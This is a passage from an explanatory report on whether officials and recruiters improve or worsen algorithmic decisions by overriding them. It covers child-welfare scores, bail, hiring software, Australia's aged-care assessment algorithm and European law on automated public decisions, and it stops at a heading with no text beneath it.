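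The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. When a score matched their judgment, the caseworkers took it as support and moved on. They dismissed middling scores as uninformative, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score clearly contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for faults in the software. They dropped one report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that nothing suggested the child was malnourished and that he had soap to wash with. Another caseworker was surprised by a score but said "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

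Some of the caseworkers' criticisms were accurate. The model used no information from the new report, so its score could not account for a parent who had recently started drinking during a divorce. But the caseworkers never criticised a score that matched their own judgement, though those scores had the same gaps. They also guessed wrongly about how the model worked, such as assuming that it used parents' criminal records. The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and they can't show whether the children would have been better off if the teams had followed its scores.

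The county's larger trial, which Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported in 2025, also found a small effect. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to drop low-risk ones.

Haim and Vaithianathan's study of a large western county, where only morning teams could see the score, had similar results. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some cases to a less formal assessment, but these effects were small and faded over time. Teams consulted the score more often as the months passed, so they may have learned from it or just got used to looking at it without changing their decisions.

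The design of that study limits what it can prove. Its abstract describes a comparison of changes in the morning and afternoon sessions before and after the tool arrived, but according to the limitations section, unreliable time records made this comparison impossible. The teams that chose to open the score may also have differed from those that did not.

Another test avoided some of these problems by comparing children just above and just below the boundaries between coloured risk bands. These children had nearly identical predicted risks but appeared in different colours on the screen. Teams sent a larger share of children for investigation when the colour changed from orange to red, while most other colour changes made no difference. Where a colour boundary is placed can therefore affect whether a family is investigated.

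### Why the results differ

The Polish counsellors and the Colorado caseworkers may have had more in common than it appears from the numbers, because both mostly kept the answer they started with. In Poland, the computer's profile took effect unless a counsellor changed it. In Douglas County, caseworkers formed their own view first, then decided whether the software's output was reason enough to abandon it.

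Officials also need information that the software lacks, and time to use it. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account and the correct records, and they spent 25 to 35 minutes on each call. The Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and bail judges often have only a few minutes for each defendant. But extra information can also make decisions worse, as it did for the weaker bail judges.

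The Allegheny and bail studies also tested different abilities. A worker who sees that a family has had six earlier reports can correct a score that counted none, because the answer is in the file, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss court next month. Officials may therefore be good at catching errors in the data and poor at improving a forecast that has used the data correctly. The home-help council could reasonably trust a caseworker to notice that Mr Brook's 62 is above 60, but have more doubts about the same caseworker's hunch that Mrs Allen will soon recover.

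Officials also consider who will get the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the 2011 change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges there could already see the risk levels, and the new policy added a recommendation about how to act on them. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the policy required them to look. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the high-risk threshold.

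The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. In Albright's explanation, a judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. This gives officials a reason to accept advice whether or not they believe it. It may also explain why both changed decisions in Douglas County favoured investigating, since a team that ignores a score of 20 will have to justify that decision if the child is later hurt, while few people will hear about an unnecessary visit.

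Having to justify an override can discourage both harmful and corrective ones. Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop reports that the screen labelled mandatory, and they still dropped about a third. The requirement probably discouraged some overrides of each kind. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a similar requirement for their county, where teams would have to give reasons for not investigating a high-risk child, because scores have so little effect when officials may freely ignore them. In the bail study, the judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, so making every override harder would have discouraged both groups.

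## Do HR staff make hiring fairer when they reject an algorithm's advice?

Employers often learn how their decisions turned out, which bail judges and child-protection teams seldom do. They see whether a new employee stays or leaves, and in some jobs they measure how much work each person does, but they learn little about the applicants they rejected. Hiring software also makes overrides easy to spot. A test or ranking applies the same standard to every applicant, so the records show when a recruiter picks the person ranked ninth over the person ranked second.

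"Fairer" also has more than one meaning. Applicants may want to be judged by the same criteria as everyone else, or they may want women and men to have equal chances. An override can serve one aim but harm the other, and most studies measure only one.

### Green, yellow and red

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Until then, HR managers had relied on interviews and résumés. The test asked about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. Based on the answers, an algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider these ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

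The firms' main problem was turnover. They paid for several weeks of training, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare sites that had it with sites that did not yet. After controlling for local unemployment and each site's trend, they found that workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

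They then looked at managers who hired against the colours. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Suppose six green and four yellow people apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Hiring that yellow applicant ahead of the four remaining greens counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 18, if the manager hires three yellows ahead of all six greens. The exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average across the nearly 3,700 groups of applicants in the data. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for some managers having few green applicants to choose from.

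Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. At the same site and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test also helped less at sites where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site with a rate one standard deviation above average.

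### Private information or poor judgement?

When a manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one, the firm cannot tell why. The manager may have information the test doesn't capture, such as how well the applicant handled a difficult interview question. The manager may also just like people with the same hobbies, or be overconfident about reading faces.

Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they had better information, those who made more exceptions would hire better workers. Those managers hired worse ones, so some exceptions must have come from mistakes or from bias, meaning any preference that does not serve the firm. The data cannot separate favouritism from honest misjudgement, and the result does not show that every exception was bad.

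The result has other possible explanations. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly be counted as making an exception. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The green applicants may also have been unusually weak in the months when managers made exceptions. To check, the researchers followed people whom a manager had passed over but who joined the firm in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, and the estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

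Managers might also have been accepting workers who would leave sooner but do better work. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this.

The firms did not assign discretion at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed from other managers in ways the study did not control for. The workers also did a single task alone, and the HR managers generally did not supervise them after hiring. Hoffman and colleagues thought a manager's judgement might be more useful in skilled jobs. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that human judgement can reduce the benefits of such tools, but that this does not justify replacing people entirely.

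Length of stay is a poor measure of fairness. Someone may stay in a job because nobody else will hire them. It also does not show who missed out on a job. The exception rate does not distinguish a manager who made exceptions for disabled applicants who had scored lower because of the personality questions from one who made them for friends. In a 2008 study of a retail chain, the economists David Autor and David Scarborough found that minority applicants scored lower on a job test on average, but that the test lengthened stays without measurably reducing minority hiring.

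### A fair adviser and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination directly, in an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding sets of four numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

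The researchers then trained two versions of software to predict how each applicant had done. The "fair" adviser used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" adviser also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" adviser was fair only in the sense that it ignored gender and nationality. It still used income, which may differ between men and women.

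Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had added up more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw the fair adviser's grades, and a third saw the generic adviser's. The researchers told those with an adviser which one they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

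Summaries of the results seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), from a team within the Joint Research Centre, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead stressed that they were just as likely to follow either adviser. The paper supports the second statement fully and the first only in part. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the rate was similar for both advisers. Participants rejected much of the advice, but it still influenced them, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances after the researchers allowed for age, education and the other facts on the screen.

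Participants deciding alone tended to favour women. With the fair adviser this preference disappeared, and with the generic adviser it became a preference for men. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that the reversal was clearest among male participants. On nationality, Italians deciding alone treated Italian and German applicants alike, while Germans favoured Germans. The generic adviser pushed choices against Italians, most strongly among Italian participants. The fair adviser did not reduce the Germans' bias.

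So the freedom to override did not protect women or Italians from the discriminatory adviser, and it let German participants act on a preference that would not have affected their choices if they had followed the fair adviser. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with either adviser or with none. This differs slightly from selective adherence, because the advice did not strengthen anyone's preferences.

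The overrides did not produce better hires either. With either adviser, HR staff chose applicants who had solved an average of about 60 sums. Following the fair adviser would have raised the average to 61, and following the generic, discriminatory one would have raised it to 65. Those figures may overstate the software's performance, because the researchers had too few applicants to keep a separate group for testing. Still, following the discriminatory adviser seemed to pay more, so participants had a financial reason to prefer it.

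### Company interests and the missing instructions

Real recruiters face a similar conflict. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw their job as representing the employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest that recruiters will not reliably reject a discriminatory ranking if their employer seems happy with it.

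The interviewees believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation, and soft qualities such as interview performance, better than software. But they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, which leaves recruiters who make poor exceptions with little reason to stop.

Asking staff about their habits would not provide the missing evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants who said they had relied on the software were no more likely than other participants to have followed it. Participants also rated the two advisers as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one might lead them to discriminate.

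### When the language model prefers one race

In a 2025 American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were not professional recruiters, though many had some experience of hiring. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

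The researchers simulated the advice of a language model so that they could control its bias. The moderate version matched the racial preferences they had measured in three real models, and the severe version recommended candidates of only one race. They also reversed the preferences, to see whether people would follow a bias that contradicted common stereotypes. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

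| Advice | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 9% |

Participants resisted the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then only slightly. Those who rated the advice as poor still often shifted their choices towards it. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

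The results of this experiment differ greatly from those of the European one. One likely reason is that Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good and then asked participants to choose three, so they had to break a tie and could use the advice to do it. The European participants could see differences in age, income and education, and had opinions about them. A recruiter with 20 nearly identical applications is probably in a position closer to that of the American participants.

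The quality of the software may also matter. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that as recruitment software improves, the people overseeing it have less reason to make an effort, so an employer may have to choose between better software and more attentive staff.

People can also weigh the same score differently depending on which candidate received it. *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings that a high score from the software helped male candidates more than female ones, and that raters' attitudes to gender also affected their ratings. An employer could therefore treat women worse even if a check of its software found no bias.

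### Recruiters who improved the list

Field data from Denmark are more favourable to recruiters. Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search its database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023 its software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. The screen hides names, photographs and gender. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

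| Candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

By this measure, recruiters made the list more equal when they rejected some of its suggestions. The result was most equal when they read the list and then searched for more people themselves. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

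But recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ. The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, whether or not they suited the job, so a run of engineering vacancies could lower it even if no recruiter preferred men. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, and the final hiring decision can undo the effect of earlier steps. HR Reporter's *‘AI is just a mirror of our bias’* describes a study of nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms in which gender-balanced shortlists changed the final hiring far less than expected.

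In another field experiment, by contrast, the software favoured women more than recruiters did. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States, then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Part of that advantage might be circular, since most of the hundred largest American companies use the tool and may have hired the people it scored highly.

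The recruiters' marks in this experiment varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their marks for all the later ones, while the tool judged the answers more independently. An override might replace the tool's score with this kind of judgment, but the experiment did not test overrides, because the recruiters never saw the tool's scores.

Whether overrides make hiring fairer therefore depends a good deal on the software. The Danish recruiters improved a list that underrepresented women. The American recruiters would probably have made the shortlist less diverse by replacing the tool's choices with their own. An employer can tell whether overrides make its hiring fairer only by comparing the software's choices, the recruiters' choices and the final hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software,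 recommends experiments that include people deciding without the software, and warns that human review means little unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

### When the employer is the state

None of these studies measured overrides by a public employer, although such employers use the same kind of software. Avery and colleagues cite a 2023 report that eight of the ten largest American federal agencies rely on algorithmic screening for some jobs. Public recruiters probably get tired and cling to first impressions much as private ones do. A public body that keeps the software's rankings could calculate each manager's exception rate, as Hoffman and colleagues did.

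The law treats public and private hiring differently, however. A private firm may generally hire whom it likes if it does not discriminate unlawfully, and it bears much of the harm from a bad exception itself. British law requires the civil service to select people on merit, through fair and open competition. Germany's constitution gives every German equal access to public office according to aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement, and an unsuccessful candidate can ask a court to halt an appointment. The Italian teachers who went to court over their postings had a complaint of this kind, and the ministry could not have answered it by showing that their lower-scoring colleagues were doing well in the job.

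Merit rules also change what counts as a good reason for an override. Suppose the home-help council ranks applicants for an assessor post, and a manager wants to hire the third-ranked applicant because he was an excellent temp there. Hoffman and colleagues would call this private information, and it is the best reason a firm can have for an exception. It is a doubtful reason in a public competition, because the two higher-ranked applicants never had the chance to impress the manager in the same way. The council could give all the applicants that chance by asking each of them for references.

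Software can rank candidates by something other than merit. For example, a model may predict who will stay longest, which the council may want but which is not obviously the same as being good at the job. If the advertisement promised selection on experience and judgement, a manager who rejects the model's top-ranked candidate may be following the advertised criteria.

A public employer that wants to correct a gender imbalance has less freedom than the Danish recruiters. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in parts of the public service where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in a case brought by a teacher, Hellmut Marschall, it accepted a similar rule from another German state. That rule let the employer choose a man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women. The Court required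 employers to assess every candidate objectively and said the reasons for choosing a man must not discriminate against women.

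## What happened when Australia stopped assessors overriding an aged-care algorithm?

On 1 November 2025 the Australian government stopped aged-care assessors from changing the level of home-support funding that an algorithm calculates for an older person. The main reason was consistency. Within a year the Senate, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system for the public, had all called for people to be able to overrule the algorithm.

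### From an interview to one of eight levels

To get help at home under the programme, called Support at Home, a person first has an assessment, in person or by telephone. The assessor, who works for an organisation under contract to the government, asks about the person's health and daily life and types the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Depending on the answers, she also uses one or more of the tool's 11 standard clinical tests, which cover areas such as mobility, memory and depression. An algorithm then places the person at one of eight levels of continuing support, directs them to a more basic programme, or finds them ineligible. When the scheme began, the levels were worth between about A$11,000 and A$78,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

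The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described the funding calculation's three layers in papers it released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer measures what the person can do, and the second considers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and help. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets out the first two layers. The Rules do not include the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a weight fitted to data.

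The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based", which is accurate for the first two layers, but the third is closer to a trained model. An applicant could not have worked out her level from the Rules and a copy of her own answers. Independent experts would also have needed the equations, although an official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that they could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

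After the assessment, a delegate, who has the legal authority to decide, approves the result. A new edition of the assessment manual, prepared for release on 31 October 2025, limited what assessors and delegates could change.

| What an assessor might want to do | Position from 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Raise a person's continuing home support from level 3 to level 4 | Not allowed |
| Recommend restorative, transition or end-of-life care instead | Allowed |
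| Recommend residential care | Allowed, if she is not also recommending continuing home support |
| Correct a mistake in the assessment | A delegate must request the correction within 42 days of the decision |

The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. It also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

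The department said it was "clarifying" when assessors could override the algorithm. But on the eve of the change, its talking points for calls to assessment organisations described these circumstances as "now limited". The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget, about 18 months earlier, to remove the override. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had expected to be able to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant in the group that had worked on the tool's design, regarded the final system as a betrayal of the group's intentions.

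### The government's case

The government's argument starts with limited money. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for a continuing Support at Home place, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). An assessor who raises one person from level 3 to level 4 spends money that could have helped somebody in that queue. If some assessors did this often and others rarely, a person's funding would depend partly on which assessor visited, much as American disability claimants' chances have depended on the judge.

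The department also denied that it had removed clinical judgement. Assessors still decide which tests to use and what to record, and the algorithm then gives people with similar needs the same funding. This division of work is reasonable if assessors are better at establishing the facts about a person than at turning them into a sum of money. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, seemed to do well when the file contained the right answer. The division works less well if the form has no place for an important fact.

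Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, made a similar argument in October 2026. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) quotes him as saying there had "always been human oversight", because a person carried out every assessment. He accepted that the system sometimes made mistakes, but thought it fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. He said the median wait for an assessment was now under a month, compared with as long as ten months before.

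That comparison is too favourable to the new system because it sets a typical wait against one of the longest. The Inspector-General cites official figures showing a median wait of 27 days in 2024–25, the last full year before the change, and 14 days in 2020–21. Waiting times are also weak evidence about the override, since an assessor can disagree with a level only after doing the assessment.

The government has a stronger legal position than it had with the Targeted Compliance Framework, where Parliament had given officials a discretion that the software ignored. The Aged Care Act requires officials to set levels by the criteria in the Rules, and the department concluded that those criteria do not allow officials to choose a different level. If that is correct, the software does not restrict any discretion the law gives officials. Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of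 the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. Both schemes left people to contest a figure that software had produced, but Robodebt used a test that was not in the law, while most of the aged-care test is in the Rules.

### What the 22,000 assessments tested

The department often points out that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. Assessors completed these 22,002 assessments using an early version of the tool in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The trial's main purpose was to collect data for designing the funding levels.

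The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed the data for the department, which has released part of the firm's report. The reviewers considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. They also considered it important that the department might keep a human making the final decision. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

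The review therefore neither supports removing the override nor argues against it. When Taylor Fry wrote it, the department expected further testing to help determine how much final responsibility a human should keep.

The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Assessors hardly used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, took the depression test, and the same was true of each of the two continence tests. This was probably because few people met the criteria for these three tests. The low numbers left less information about some of the people whose needs are hardest to score.

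Aged Care Guide reports later testimony at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* adds that officials had not consulted anyone on its final form. The testimony about trials seems to contradict the department's figure, but they can both be true, because a trial can supply the data for an algorithm without testing the finished product. To test it, the department would have had to apply the final version to people outside the trial and check whether the levels paid for the help they needed. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says there are no studies of how well such assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

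The department told the Ombudsman that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. Those assessments are a much better basis than the trial alone, but they also took place before the new Act came into force.

### Complaints, reviews and disputed results

The Inspector-General thinks the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability early in its calculation. A woman with dementia may be able to shower and dress herself but not know when to, or how to do it safely without someone watching. The algorithm may count her as independent and direct her towards a low level of support before it considers her memory. The Inspector-General has heard from people whose results were so far from their needs that they felt they had to move into residential care.

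The Inspector-General also challenged the government's argument about money. Residential care costs taxpayers around A$123,000 per person each year, compared with around A$30,000 for support at home, so giving people too little help at home may cost more in the end. The difference between these averages overstates the saving, because people in residential care generally need more help to begin with. But even a short delay in moving there would pay for a good deal of home support.

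One petitioner described a result of this kind in *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. Her partner has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength, and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the old programme, the partner received the third of four funding levels, worth roughly A$40,000 a year. After a reassessment, the algorithm chose the third of eight levels, worth about A$22,000. The couple could not afford to make up the difference and expected to give up the physiotherapy. This is one family's account, and it doesn't include the answers the assessor recorded, so an outsider cannot tell whether the fault was in the answers, the formula or the funding set for that level.

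People with motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles, had a different problem because their needs can increase quickly. MND Australia said in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that assessors, families and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool. The government later created an urgent pathway for older people with the disease. Because this exception was written into the rules, it should treat everyone with the diagnosis alike, but it doesn't help people with rarer illnesses that progress just as fast.

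Anyone who disagrees with a level can ask the department to review it within 28 days. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

| Outcome of the review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This high rate is weak evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong overall, because people who ask for a review are much more likely to have had a bad result. The government expected about half a million assessments in the year, so even several hundred requests would be a tiny share. But many frail people never challenge a decision, and some of the 215 who withdrew may have given up. The reviewers presumably had to apply the same Rules as the assessors. If so, many of the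 changed decisions came from correcting an answer rather than disagreeing with the formula.

The department suggested that wrong answers were often to blame for incorrect assessments. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* calls this inconsistent, since the department had forbidden assessors to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had "missed the point".

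In mid-2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing made answers easier to correct. According to its *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 7* (2026), an assessor can now amend and resubmit an assessment that has been returned to her. This helps if she ticked the wrong box. But The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thought the change created extra work while avoiding the deeper problems.

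Editing answers may also bring back discretion in a less visible form, as a generous tick on Mrs Carter's home-help form could. An assessor who changes an answer only because level 3 seems too low has in effect overridden the algorithm without saying so. The department would then find it harder to check whether assessors treat similar people alike than if it allowed open overrides and recorded them.

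### Parliament and the Ombudsman in 2026

On 9 February 2026, Monique Ryan asked the minister in the House of Representatives whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). At a Senate committee hearing in April, the independent senator David Pocock asked what human assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their written observations. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight.

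In mid-April the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation. At first the office was examining complaints about the tool rather than the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia objected to this limit. An investigator who checks how staff handled each complaint may find that everyone followed the correct procedure, even if the formula gives too little weight to dementia.

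Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override. On 2 July the Senate voted, with backing from several parties, to return decisions about support levels to human assessors. The government did not accept this, and the petition about the brain-tumour patient accuses it of blocking the bill in the House of Representatives.

On the day of the vote, Rae announced a different solution, which Parliament approved in October. From 11 January 2027, an assessor will be able to advise the department that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, that person's level can be set through what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". The Inspector-General said in July that the plan lacked detail and fell well short of a human override.

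Escalation is, as Rae said, "importantly different" from override. With an override, the people who handle the case could change a level they think is wrong, whereas with escalation they have to persuade the department that the tool could not properly assess the person. A smaller group of officials would make the exceptions, which should help them treat similar cases alike. But they would see only the cases that assessors send them, and with half a million assessments a year, a referral rate of 1% would mean 5,000 cases.

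The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of 26 October, which concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was to explain automated decisions, publish their rules and give people a way to seek review, and the second was to have a body audit such decisions. The Ombudsman welcomed the published information but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results, and without more openness the tool remained a "technological black box".

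The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department introduced and ran the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. The findings support better explanations and a way to correct mistakes, but they cannot show how many people would benefit from an override or whether assessors would use it well. The Weekly Times reports that the Ombudsman also criticised the department for introducing the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, and that the government accepted six of the ten recommendations.

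It did not adopt the most important one, which was to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first ground is fairly narrow, because a delegate would have to explain what the algorithm had missed clinically. The second could apply to almost anyone, since most people would be better off with more help. If delegates read it broadly, the eight levels would become little more than suggestions, and the government's worry about unequal treatment would be justified.

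A Senate committee sided with the critics in an interim report in November. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately. In early December, assessors still could not change anyone's continuing level of support.

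The government has also announced an independent review of the algorithms that set funding levels and priorities. The review should report to Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask several clinicians to assess the same applicants separately, then compare their answers with the algorithm's. This would show how often clinicians think the algorithm sets levels too low and how often they disagree with each other about the same person's level.

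## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

The Australian dispute was about whether anyone should be able to overrule the software. European legislatures and courts have partly answered that question. Some laws limit which decisions an authority may automate. Others allow the software but require a person to take part, or let the citizen ask for one.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

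Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue some decisions entirely by machine. According to Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, another legal provision must permit this, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is the latitude courts leave an authority in applying a vague term, for example when examiners decide whether an essay deserves a pass. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, permits automated notices about the German broadcasting fee under the same limits.

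If a German statute gave everyone with 60 points a right to the home-help grant, the legislature could let software award it. If the statute said only that the council "may" pay, an official would have to decide, even if the council had published a threshold. German law also requires an authority that uses such software to consider relevant facts the applicant provides that the software would miss. Mrs Carter's seizures could therefore affect how the council assessed her, but the threshold would stay at 60.

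An authority that always uses its discretion in the same way in ordinary cases could arguably put that practice into code and have officials handle only cases with special circumstances. But the software would first have to recognise those cases.

Finland's parliament passed general rules in 2023, after its constitutional law committee and the parliamentary ombudsman identified serious problems with automated decisions. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, explain that Finnish authorities may automate a decision only if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already done the part that does. A caseworker could therefore read the doctor's letter and decide the score, and software could then apply the threshold. Software may make the final decision only if it follows coded rules, though trained models may assist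 officials. If the applicant asks for an administrative review, a person must usually carry it out.

The Finnish rule depends on somebody recognising which cases need individual consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that discretion in legal wording can be hard to spot, and that designers make their own choices when they turn that wording into rules. The American teams that coded "undue hardship" as an income below the poverty line made such a choice.

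France allows more automation but restricts software that changes its own rules. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a statute that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their judgement of individual cases and, with self-learning software, could not know which rules had produced a decision. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the statute with conditions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). An authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm handled the case.

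The French ruling seems to allow a trained model that stays fixed until officials approve an update. But an approved update could reverse Mrs Allen's result, and the authority would then have to explain the new result to her.

### A right to a human decision

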